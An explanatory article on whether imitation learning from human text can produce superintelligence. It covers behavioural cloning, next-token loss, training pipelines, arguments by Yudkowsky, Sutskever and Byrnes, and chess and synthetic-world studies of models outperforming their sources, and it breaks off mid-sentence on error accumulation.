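# Whether imitation learning from human data can lead to artificial superintelligence

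## What is imitation learning, and how do language models use it?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to reproduce what a demonstrator did in a given situation, without any measure of whether the action was good. Engineers have applied it to self-driving vehicles since the late 1980s, and later to helicopters and robot arms. It is also the first and largest stage of training large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which get much of their ability by learning to predict text that people wrote. Some researchers think that more imitation learning could lead to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Others see it as a first stage, or think it will fall short of superintelligence. This disagreement matters for policy because many proposals to slow AI development would restrict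 the training of language models, and such restrictions would delay superintelligence less if it came by another route.

### Learning from demonstrations

The simplest form of imitation learning, behavioural cloning, needs only a list of situations, each paired with the action a person took in it. Training adjusts the system until it produces the action when given only the situation. An early example is ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. Dean Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a network whose input was a 30-by-32-pixel picture of the road and whose 30 output units stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. While a person drove at about four miles an hour, the network received the latest camera image as input and the person's current steering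 direction as the desired output. After about five minutes, it could steer the van by itself at up to 20 miles an hour, although nobody had programmed in what a road looks like.

Pomerleau ran into two problems that imitation learning still has. Competent drivers stay in the middle of the road, so the demonstrations had no examples of recovering from the edge, and a network that drifted slightly would soon face views that weren't in its training data. To address the first problem, he shifted and rotated each image in software to create 14 extra views, each with a corrected steering direction. The second problem appeared on a dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network had learned to steer largely by the ditch, so when it drove back with the ditch on its left, it swerved from one side of the road to the other. It had matched the driver's actions on the outward trip for the wrong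 reason, and nothing in the training could have revealed this.

Let s be a situation, a the demonstrator's action, and π(a | s) the probability that the system gives to that action. A survey of the field, *Imitation Learning* (2021), defines the loss, the number that training reduces, as the average of −log π(a | s) over all the pairs. The loss is zero only if the system gives probability 1 to every action the demonstrator took. It does not measure the outcomes of those actions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) allows the demonstrator to follow any rule, good or bad, and the learner succeeds to the extent that its results come close to the demonstrator's.

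Reinforcement learning instead trains a system on its own attempts, rewarding those that score well. A van that learned this way would drive itself, receive perhaps a point for every metre it stayed on the road, and shift towards steering that scored more points. It could discover a manoeuvre that no driver had shown it. But it would have to find good steering by trial and error before any reward could reinforce it, and somebody would have to define a score that captures good driving. Foster and colleagues note that people can often demonstrate a task far more easily than they can define a reward for it, and that imitation avoids the trial and error, so training tends to need less data and be more stable.

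### Next-token prediction has the same form

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training scores it on the token that actually followed. The score for one token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave it, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) writes out the loss for a whole text as the sum:

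Loss = −[log p(first token) + log p(second | first) + log p(third | first, second) + …]

Take the text "the dog barked", treat each word as one token, and suppose that a half-trained model gives these probabilities (the logarithms are natural ones):

| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | −log p |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| dog | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| barked | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Sum | | 7.60 |

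Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.0005, the model's probability for the whole text, and −log 0.0005 is again 7.60. If a training step raises the probability of "barked" from 0.25 to 0.50, the loss drops to 6.91. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 250,000, about the size now in use, would have a loss of 12.4 on each token.

This is the behavioural-cloning loss. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstrator is whoever wrote the text. Each action adds a token to the end of the text, and the longer text is the next situation. Foster and colleagues set out this equivalence formally. As in the van example, the loss contains no term for quality. If the training text had read "the dog meowed", raising the probability of "meowed" would have lowered the loss.

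A predictor of this kind becomes an actor when software repeatedly draws a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, stresses in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) how unusual it is that predicting the next token converts mechanically into outputting it. A person predicts someone else's speech as incoming sound but speaks by sending commands to the larynx, and there is no simple way to convert the predicted sound into those commands.

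The word "imitation" is disputed. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argues that such a model is more like an actress who can play you by guessing which mistakes you will make, without being prone to them herself. He accepts the description of the loss, but objects to what "imitation" implies about the ability the task may require.

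Language models also face ALVINN's drift problem. One odd token early in an answer leaves the model continuing a text unlike those it trained on, which may lead to further errors. Foster and colleagues prove that the length of an answer does not by itself widen the gap between the model's score and the demonstrator's, provided that the whole answer earns one bounded score and that some setting of the model's parameters could reproduce the demonstrator exactly. They suspect that errors pile up in practice because of imperfect training rather than a basic limit of next-token prediction. But the second condition is strong, and real language models surely don't meet it. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that when no setting matches the demonstrator, the error of any next-token method can exceed the best achievable error by a factor that grows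 with length. This is a worst-case bound, so it leaves open how often long answers go wrong in this way.

### Temperature and in-context learning

A setting called the temperature affects how software draws each token. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while 0.5 turns them into roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Near zero, the model always gives the most probable token. Temperature doesn't change the weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, but it can greatly affect how well the model performs. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) ran chess-playing imitators at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5 and found that playing strength depended heavily on the setting.

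In-context learning also leaves the weights fixed. The model uses new information in its input. For example, a user can type in the rules of an invented card game and ask for a good move, and the model may well find one even though the game appears nowhere in its training data. The learning lasts only while the rules remain in the input. Continual learning is lasting growth in knowledge and skill after the main training has ended, and whether language models can achieve it is a separate and much harder question.

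### How developers train a model in 2026

The companies with the strongest models publish little about how they train them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the model was pretrained on internet text, other datasets and text generated by other models, then post-trained, but does not break down the stages. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 states that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The details have to come from reports by developers who release their models openly, in particular the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It seems reasonable to assume that the closed models go through similar stages, in proportions that outsiders do not know.

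Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens and the larger DeepSeek-V4 model on 33 trillion. The K2 Team reports that this stage supplies most of the model's knowledge and takes most of the computing power. Many developers then continue with the same objective on a smaller, more carefully chosen selection that is heavy in mathematics, code and long documents. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this "mid-training" is meant to instill habits, such as checking and backtracking, that reinforcement learning can strengthen later. All of this is imitation, but some of the text being imitated now comes from other models. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2 Team's pretraining data are synthetic, meaning that other models wrote or rewrote them.

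**Fine-tuning on examples.** Developers next train the model on requests paired with good responses. This is also imitation, because the loss is the same sum of −log p as before, but the developers now choose whose responses the model imitates.

**Reinforcement learning from human preferences.** People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model then writes answers, and training raises the probability of those that the reward model scores highly. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes preference training as the third stage of a pipeline that frontier models share. It is not imitation by the definition above, because the model learns from its own attempts and people act as judges rather than demonstrators. Developers use it where answers can't be checked automatically. *Rufus-Air*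 (2026), a published post-training recipe, gives this reason for its own preference stage.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** bases the reward on an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct or the software passes a test. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum 2's developers preferred this method because every problem in their training set had an unambiguous check, so they could avoid using a reward model and the errors it would introduce. This is not imitation either, and human judgement enters only through the choice of problems and checks.

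That is the textbook order, but actual training recipes depart from it. The K2 Team trained separate specialists by reinforcement learning in five areas, merged them into one model, and then fine-tuned it on demonstrations. DeepSeek's researchers trained each of their specialists on examples first and then by reinforcement learning. They then trained a single model to match the specialists' probabilities on outputs it had written itself. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, notes that an earlier DeepSeek model, R1, went through two rounds of training on examples followed by reinforcement learning, with the second set of examples drawn from the model's own best outputs.

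Recipes like these make the term "imitation" ambiguous. Such a stage uses an imitation loss, but the demonstrator is a model already improved by reinforcement learning, so the copy also acquires what that model learned through reinforcement learning. In the strict sense, imitation learning from human data covers training the base model on human-written text and fine-tuning it on human-written examples, but not training a model on its own best attempts.

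### What counts as superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially all domains. Knowing more facts than any person, as language models have for a long time, is not enough to meet this definition. The *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts the model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need over 50,000 years to read it all. Chess programs, which have outplayed people for decades, do not meet the definition either, because their skill is limited to a single task.

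Byrnes gives more demanding examples of what an AI would have to do, such as founding an innovative company and running it for years, or inventing a new scientific paradigm, all without human guidance. He compares this to what humanity as a whole did, progressing from Pleistocene Africa to science and industry without anyone supplying training data. A superintelligence should be able to make comparable progress, and quickly.

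### Three answers

Can imitation of people lead there? Most positions come down to one of three answers.

1. *Imitation is enough by itself.* The nearest thing to a written case is Yudkowsky's argument that the difficulty of predicting human text does not stop at human intelligence, although he does not claim that prediction alone will reach superintelligence.
2. *Imitation is a first stage on which other training builds.* This is the working practice of developers such as DeepSeek, and *What Broke & Why* sums up the recipe as imitation to establish form and reinforcement to push judgment.
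3. *Another kind of learning is needed.* Byrnes holds that language models draw their abilities almost entirely from imitation and will not get far past human data, so that superintelligence will come from a different paradigm, a family of AI systems with another basic way of learning.

A developer can follow the second answer in practice without believing that it leads to superintelligence. A system that began by imitating human text but got most of its ability from later training would fall under the second answer rather than the third, even if little of the imitation remained visible in the end. Byrnes thinks an AI can accomplish impressive things only by copying people who can do them or by searching for actions that will achieve its goal. He thinks superintelligence requires this kind of search at full power. He allows that someone might modify language models to work that way, but considers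 a new paradigm more likely. Much of the disagreement between supporters of the second and third answers is therefore about how much reinforcement learning adds to a base model, which can be measured.

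## Does predicting human text stop at human level?

Yudkowsky's 2023 post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, is still the standard argument that a model trained on human writing can become more capable than the best of the writers. He asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and assigning probabilities to the next word of every text on the Internet. He thinks this job can require more intelligence than even the smartest of the writers had, because a writer often has advantages that a predictor lacks. The writer may know how the text will end, may have worked on it for days, or may just be copying down what happened. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a post in the newsletter AGI Friday, is one of the more recent arguments for the same conclusion.

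### A hash printed before its string

His clearest example uses a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any string of characters into a jumble of set length. Anyone can compute the jumble from the string, but for a well-designed function nobody knows a practical way to get from the jumble to a matching string other than trying strings until one fits.

Predicting a page of text well can require an ability that no person has, even if an ordinary person wrote the page. Suppose a web page lists hashes, each followed by the string it encodes, and every string is eight random lower-case letters. The person who made the page only had to pick some letters, run the hash function, and print the output before the letters. The predictor sees the hash first and must assign probabilities to the letters. If it can't reverse the function, it can do no better than assign 1/26 to each letter, which gives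 a loss of 3.26 per letter (treating each letter as a token) and 26.1 for the string. If it could reverse the function, its loss would be near zero. Finding the string by trial and error could take 209 billion attempts, and each extra letter would multiply that number by 26.

Most text isn't like this, but Yudkowsky argues that a good deal of it has the same asymmetry. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, and the scientists might not have needed the experiment if they could have reliably predicted the result. News stories report events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. A person can spend an hour writing a rap verse, while the model has to predict each word in a fixed number of computational steps. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, another forum post, adds the example of games played by Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any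 person. People posted those games online, but a model would need to play chess at Stockfish's level to predict the moves as well as possible.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to human mistakes. Someone asked to make up random words might say "mongo" without effort. A mind that had read the person's social media history would need to understand that person in remarkable detail to give "mongo" a 20% probability in advance. He concludes that language models are training on a task "harder than being an actual human", and that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as people do.

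### Asking for a more capable person

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a related argument in a March 2023 conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He called text "a projection of the world" and said that a network that compresses text well must learn something about the process that produced it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel then put to him the objection that next-token prediction can match human performance but not surpass it.

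Sutskever replied that one could ask a good enough network what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do, even if no such person exists. He argued that the network would have learned from ordinary people's text how thoughts, feelings and ideas lead to behaviour, and could extrapolate to someone with "far greater mental ability than the rest of us". He said this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". In the same interview, he said the final form of a human-level AI would quite likely differ from the models of the time. By November 2025, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he was saying that the age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research.

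Yudkowsky's argument is about what a predictor might have to know. Sutskever also proposes a way to extract that knowledge, and his proposal could fail even if Yudkowsky is right.

### Does training reach what perfect prediction would need?

The hash example shows that predicting text can require more than human ability, but also that a model can fail to learn that ability. A network trained on the page of hashes would learn to give each letter a probability of 1/26 and would almost certainly never do better. Training makes many small adjustments, each of which lowers the loss a little, and a half-correct method for reversing a hash doesn't lower the loss at all. Yudkowsky himself says that a GPT obviously won't learn to factor large numbers from a list of them. A model is more likely to get better at predicting results sections, because a partial understanding of chemistry does help in guessing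 how a reaction turned out.

Readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* have argued over this gap for years. One later reviewer agreed that predicting text keeps rewarding ability past human level, but called the reasoning for this invalid. Another objected to the comparison with "being an actual human", a task that also has no ceiling, since a more intelligent person would be better at it. This second objection seems strong. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. Predicting that input perfectly would also take unlimited ability. If the theory is right, human brains train on a task without a ceiling and still reach only human level.

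Defenders of the post answered that Yudkowsky was describing the direction in which training pushes a model, not where the model ends up. A model with human-level ability could still lower its loss by becoming more capable, so the objective does not favor stopping at that level. This is correct, and it refutes the simple claim that human data must produce a human ceiling, but it does not show that scaled-up prediction will produce superintelligence. One commenter suggested that the comparison makes sense only if it specifies how good the predictions must be. Predicting the next word almost perfectly is harder than functioning as a typical person, but predicting it fairly well may not be.

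How much training improves a model's reasoning depends on what else would lower the loss. A network has limited capacity, and it can also lower its loss by learning obscure names, the house styles of thousands of websites, or which phrases tend to follow each other. Some of the loss comes from text that no amount of intelligence could predict, such as the letters in a random password. A model could therefore become much better than people at predicting text overall while gaining little in the abilities that a superintelligence would need.

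How much a model can learn from imitation still matters when developers add other kinds of training, because the later stages start from what the imitation stage produced. The reviewer who objected to the comparison also thought the question had little practical importance by 2024, since developers were already adding synthetic data and reinforcement learning. That is fair if the goal is to forecast how a current product will behave.

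### People against models at the same task

In 1951, Claude Shannon tested how well people predict text by asking them to guess it one letter at a time. He used the number of guesses they needed to estimate how predictable English is. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) gives his estimate as 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter, and reports that Cover and King later got 1.25 to 1.35 by having people gamble on the next character.

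Researchers first compared people directly with modern language models in 2022. Until then, a commonly cited estimate put people well ahead of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. Researchers had fitted a curve to the scores of much weaker models and extended it far beyond them. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) rejected that estimate and built a game to test how well people predict the next token. They recruited 60 people from their own laboratory and a Facebook group at $30 an hour. Each player read a random piece of web text, guessed the most likely next token, saw the right answer, and then guessed the token after it.

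Over 18,530 guesses, the players were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3 on the same data. Even GPT-Neo-125M, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, beat every player. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. Part of the gap may come from the tokens, which are often odd fragments of words. When the researchers kept only whole words, 62% of the data, the gap shrank considerably. Shlegeris and colleagues cite an earlier study by Goldstein and others that found a smaller gap on a podcast transcript, with 28% for the combined guesses of 50 people and 36% for GPT-2.

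Language models are trained to estimate the probabilities of possible next tokens, not just to guess the most likely one. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) stresses this difference between language modelling and Shannon's game, in which players give their best guess. Because of this difference, Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second experiment on perplexity, which converts the average loss into a number of equally likely options. A predictor with a perplexity of 12 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

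Nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the researchers estimated the human figure indirectly. They showed 54 people passages with two candidates for the next token, the real one and one generated by GPT-2 small, and asked how likely each was. From the ratio between the two answers, they estimated the probability that people would have given to the real token. People did worse than GPT-2 small, which has only 117 million weights. This result is less solid than the first because it covers only 120 passages, some participants found the scoring confusing, and the method heavily penalizes people who are bad at expressing confidence as a percentage.

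Later researchers treat the main finding as settled. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026), which repeated Shannon's experiment in a new language, states that current models do significantly better than people. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) report that as models have improved at predicting the next word, they have become worse at explaining how people read, because human readers don't predict nearly as well. Oh and Linzen attribute the models' advantage to the amount of text they train on, their stronger memory of that text, and their stronger short-term memory of the current passage.

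None of those causes is better reasoning, which is the main reason not to read too much into the result. GPT-2 small is superhuman at next-token prediction, yet people write far more coherent text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a coherent writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor must spread its probability over all the plausible ones and use any clue that helps, including many unrelated to coherence. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) similarly argues that a model can beat people at this task and still be poor at planning.

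Sutskever's argument needs a model that has learned how people's minds produce their words, and a low loss on web text is weak evidence of that. In a cloze test, participants complete a sentence such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a ___". *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (2024) compared people's answers with the probabilities from GPT-2 and two other families of models, and found that most of the models gave the human answers far too little probability, often by several orders of magnitude. These models are old and fairly small, and larger ones may do better.

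### What a model can predict and what it writes

Even if training produces a model with superhuman knowledge of some field, its output can still be ordinary, because it outputs what it predicts will come next. For example, a model with deep knowledge of chess might be continuing the record of a game between two novices. White has left the queen where Black can take it for free. Suppose that 30% of novices in this position take the queen, 60% don't notice and push a pawn, and 10% play something else.

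| Black's move | Share of novices | Model that predicts novices | Model that plays well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the queen | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Pushes a pawn | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Average loss | | 0.90 | 2.13 |

Training favours the first model, which misses the queen in 70% of samples. Its knowledge of chess may well have helped it work out which mistakes novices make, but that knowledge doesn't lead to good play. Lowering the temperature makes its play worse here because the pawn push is the most probable move. Lowering it helps when different players make different mistakes and the good move is still the most common one, which is how a model can sometimes outscore everyone it learned from.

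The obvious remedy is to change the prompt. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* suggests telling the model that the game is between two Stockfish engines and playing whatever move it predicts. This could work for chess because the training text contains Stockfish's games, so the model has been trained to predict them. The post does not claim that any real model has learned to play this well. No comparable record exists for a scientist who is far better than any living one, so training has had no chance to correct a model that extrapolates badly to such a person's work. A commenter under the same post thought it conceivable that a model prompted with "Here is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis", and told that others had verified it, would produce a valid proof. But on the real Internet, a flawed proof usually follows a sentence like that, so a good predictor would usually produce a flawed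 one.

Byrnes makes this point against Yudkowsky in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He finds Yudkowsky's comparison of a language model with an actress misleading, because a model's predictions become its output without any separate decision about how to act on them. When a current model does something skilful, he guesses that 99% of the explanation is "because *blah* is a thing that humans would output under similar circumstances", where *blah* stands for whatever the model wrote. He supports this guess with partly made-up numbers for a hard mathematical proof, in which pretraining raises the chance of a correct answer from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 0.1% and all the later training raises it to 30%.

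If his reply is right, the model could still have superhuman knowledge, but would be less likely to use it unless the text it is continuing calls for it. Byrnes also concedes that models may generalise in ways that people don't, and that his rule of thumb could fail if developers scale up reinforcement learning far enough.

### What a controlled test would look like

These claims are hard to separate using real text, because nobody knows exactly what the authors could do or what the model had already read. An artificial domain would avoid both problems. Researchers could invent a small world, such as a grid of coloured cells that changes by fixed rules, and write programs to act as the authors. Each program would have a level from one to five, the number of steps ahead it could calculate, and would guess beyond that. Every training text would give the author's level, a starting grid, the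 author's forecast for ten steps later, and then the true outcome from the simulator. Researchers would train a model from scratch on only these texts.

The researchers could then hide the forecasts and check whether the model predicts the true outcomes better than the best author does. This would test whether training actually produces the ability that Yudkowsky's argument allows for. They could also prompt the model to write a forecast as a two-step author and measure how much of its information about the outcomes the forecast omits. They could test Sutskever's extrapolation by labeling the author as eight-step, a level absent from the training data. Repeating these tests with larger models and more complicated rules would show how far each ability grows.

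No published experiment seems to do all of this. Zhang and colleagues come closest with their chess imitators, but they measured how well the models played, not whether a model could write as a stronger player than any in its data when asked to.

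## Can a model trained on many people outperform all of them?

A model trained only to imitate a group can sometimes score higher than the group's best member. Zhang and colleagues called this "transcendence" and demonstrated it with their chess imitators, some of which played far better than anyone in their training data. They also worked out that whether it should happen depends mostly on how the people's mistakes are related.

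### Averages and votes

Suppose that k people answer the same questions. Let fᵢ(y | x) be the probability that person i gives answer y to question x, and let R(f) be the average score over the test questions, such as the share answered correctly. If f̂ is the trained imitator, transcendence means that

R(f̂) > the largest of R(f₁), R(f₂), …, R(fₖ)

Zhang and colleagues assume that each person is equally likely to have answered any given question, and that the model has unlimited data and can fit it perfectly. The loss is then lowest when the model's probabilities are the average of the people's:

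f̂(y | x) = [f₁(y | x) + f₂(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)] / k

Sampling an answer from this average at a temperature of 1 amounts to picking one of the people at random and asking them. The imitator's score is therefore the average of their scores. That average can't exceed the highest individual score, so in this setting a faithful imitator can't outperform all of them.

At a temperature near zero, the imitator's answer is in effect the result of a vote among the people it imitates. Zhang and colleagues prove that the imitator outperforms all of them at low enough temperatures if and only if its most probable answers score higher than the best person's.

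Take three chess players and a set of positions that each offer one good move and one bad one. Every player finds the good move 60% of the time. How much the vote helps depends on what the other 40% looks like:

| The players' mistakes | Imitator at temperature 1 | Imitator near temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Each player always errs in the same positions, and all three share them | 60% | 60% |
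| Each player always errs in the same positions, independently of the others | 60% | 64.8% |
| Each player errs at random, 40% of the time in every position | 60% | 100% |

In the second row, all three players are right in 0.6³ = 21.6% of positions and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%, so the majority is right in 64.8%. With 101 such players, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. In the third row, one player is enough. A player who errs at random still plays the good move more often than the bad one in every position, so a model with enough of that player's games can learn which move is good and always play it. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for a single expert whose answers are correct apart from random noise.

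Voting can also reduce accuracy. If the three players in the second row were each right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right 35.2% of the time. This happens for the same reason that a low temperature hurt the imitator of novices who overlooked a free queen.

### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained networks of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The training data included moves and results, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each network's data excluded players rated above a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The researchers then had the networks play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, and scored a game as lost if the network couldn't produce a legal move in five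 attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500 (elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the first). A player rated 450 points above an opponent should score roughly 93% against them, so the first network's gain is large, although 1500 is still far below master level. The networks surpassed their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

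The gain was concentrated in certain positions. When the 1000-capped network chose moves at a temperature of 0.001 instead of 1, its chance of winning rose by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions, according to Stockfish's estimates. This fits the idea of a vote, because weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and if they blunder in different ways, the good move remains the most common one.

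The network capped at 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues think its data was not diverse enough. In common positions, players' moves varied less in the datasets with higher caps. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player doesn't play like a 2000-rated player who does. This explanation is plausible but not well tested. It rests on three datasets, and they could measure variety only in positions that many games share, which leaves out most of the middlegame. If it is right, voting stops helping once the only mistakes left are ones most players make.

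The researchers also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers on a reading-comprehension test. They did not compare the models with the people who wrote the training text, so the result is evidence that low temperatures help, but not evidence of transcendence. They say that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can produce solutions that a human expert could not.

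### Choosing among experts and combining what they know

Lawyers write most of the text about law, but the first theorem assumes that everyone is equally likely to write about any given question. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and distinguishes three modes of transcendence. Denoising is the voting just described, selection means answering each question as the relevant expert would, and generalization means answering questions that none of the sources could.

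To study them, the researchers built an artificial world of about 25,000 fictional entities connected by 54,500 facts, such as that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss. Simulated experts, each with partial knowledge, wrote paragraphs about this world. The researchers trained a language model on the paragraphs and asked it to complete sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is ___". Because the names were invented, the model couldn't have learned the answers anywhere else.

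**Denoising** works only if the experts make different mistakes. In one test, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the others. A model trained on 100 of these experts answered over 80% of the questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but its accuracy stayed near the experts' level at a temperature of 1. The model can be accurate even though each expert is usually wrong, because about 20 experts agree on the true answer to each question while the other 80 are split among many false ones.

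**Selection** works only if people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other's, so each scores 70% on a test covering both equally. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, a model that imitates them at a temperature of 1 will score 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%. It will score 70% if both write equally about the two fields, and 54% if each writes 90% of the text in the other's field.

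Abreu and colleagues give a formula for this condition with two experts, a and b. Let r(a, x) be a's average score on question x and g(a, x) the probability that a text about x comes from a. Transcendence requires that, on average over the test questions,

[r(a, x) − r(b, x)] × [g(a, x) − g(b, x)] > 0

Unlike denoising, this works without lowering the temperature. In the artificial world, the model's accuracy was close to perfect when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

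**Generalization** requires facts that can be combined and enough examples of combining them. If one expert knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss and another knows who governs Galadron Abyss, neither can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. Researchers trained a billion-parameter model on single facts and on up to 80,000 combined questions for which one expert knew both parts, then tested it on questions for which no expert did. It got 34% right, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on simple statistics of the text. Rephrasing the facts in more varied language raised the score to 37%. The model answered nearly all the single-fact questions correctly, so it had learned the facts but usually failed to combine them.

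The score rose above 60% when the model could write down the intermediate answer, in this case Galadron Abyss, before giving the final one. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing down the intermediate answer turns generalization into selection, because each step becomes a question that some expert could have answered.

They also give a reason why a model should learn to combine facts. Memorizing the combined answers takes one entry per example, whereas storing single facts and a rule for chaining them takes one entry per fact plus a fixed amount of space for the rule. If training favors simple solutions, the model should learn the rule once the examples sufficiently outnumber the facts. But the largest training set had 80,000 examples for 54,500 facts, and the model scored only 34%. Either the rule takes a lot of space or training doesn't reliably find the simplest solution.

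### Cunningham's model

Two years earlier, *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) presented a mathematical model of the same question. The model includes close counterparts of the three modes, which Cunningham calls noise, specialization and interpolation, and adds two others.

His example of interpolation, adapted here to farming, shows how a model could answer a question that no person can. Suppose a crop's yield is a base amount plus fixed gains from fertilizer and from irrigation. Two farmers have each seen a field with fertilizer and irrigation yield 15 tonnes. The first has also seen a field with irrigation alone yield 9, and the second has seen a field with fertilizer alone yield 11. Neither can work out the yield of a field with neither treatment. A model that learned from both farmers' records could infer that fertilizer adds 6 tonnes and irrigation adds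 4, leaving a base yield of 5. The inference works only because the model assumes, correctly, that the gains add together.

The first of his two additional mechanisms is better priors, or better assumptions about which patterns the world is likely to contain. A model trained on astronomical records might pick up a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. Cunningham adds that the wording of the prompt would then matter. If asked where Venus will be on June 16th, the model should answer as people would, but it might use the cycle to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". The same gap between what a model can predict and what it writes limits Sutskever's proposal.

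A model might also outperform people by drawing on their tacit knowledge. People can often recognise a persuasive essay without being able to write one. A model that learned to predict their judgements could search for the essay they would rate highest. This goes beyond imitation as defined here, because the search uses people's predicted ratings as a score.

The model also predicts that an imitator will do worse than the people it learned from when they write down only part of what they observed, because it then has less information than they had. The same happens when they write guesses about subjects they don't know. If the two farmers recorded estimates for every possible field, the imitator would learn a blend of their beliefs and do worse than each farmer on the fields that farmer had seen.

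Cunningham distinguishes several standards for calling a model superhuman. Noise reduction and specialization can be enough for a model to beat the best single person, which is a fairly low standard. His "super-strong" standard requires beating, on each question, whoever answers that question best. Meeting it takes interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. In 2023 he had not found a clear example of a question that a language model could answer accurately but no person could.

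### How far each mode can go

Voting can find an answer that none of the sources usually gives, but only if at least one of them sometimes gives it. If two players both choose the same good move 45% of the time, and each makes a different blunder the other 55%, the good move is the most probable one in their combined games. But if every astronomer in the training data wrote that planets move in circles, a vote among them would give that answer no matter how many there were.

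Selection can at best match the leading expert on every question. No individual could do that, and a system with the skills of every specialist, available at any hour, would be extremely useful. But it would not figure out anything that was beyond all of the specialists.

Combining facts could go further, and neither Cunningham nor Abreu and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far. A million facts make about 500 billion pairs, most of which nobody has thought about. Much research consists of noticing that two known results belong together. But the questions in the artificial world specified which facts to combine, while a researcher has to work out which of the 500 billion pairs are worth considering. Abreu and colleagues also leave what they call skill discovery outside their framework. These experiments therefore support the claim that imitators can surpass every individual they learned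 from, but provide little evidence about whether an imitator could develop abilities that none of its sources had.

### Small errors over a long task

The theorems so far treat each answer separately, but founding a company or developing a scientific theory takes many steps. Even if an imitator copies its sources almost perfectly at each step, the kind of drift that affected Pomerleau's van can make it perform far worse than they do over the whole task.

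Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the damage. Let T be the number of steps, with each step costing at most 1, and let J be the expected total cost. Let ε be the probability that the imitator chooses a different action from the demonstrator in the situations that the demonstrator encounters. Then

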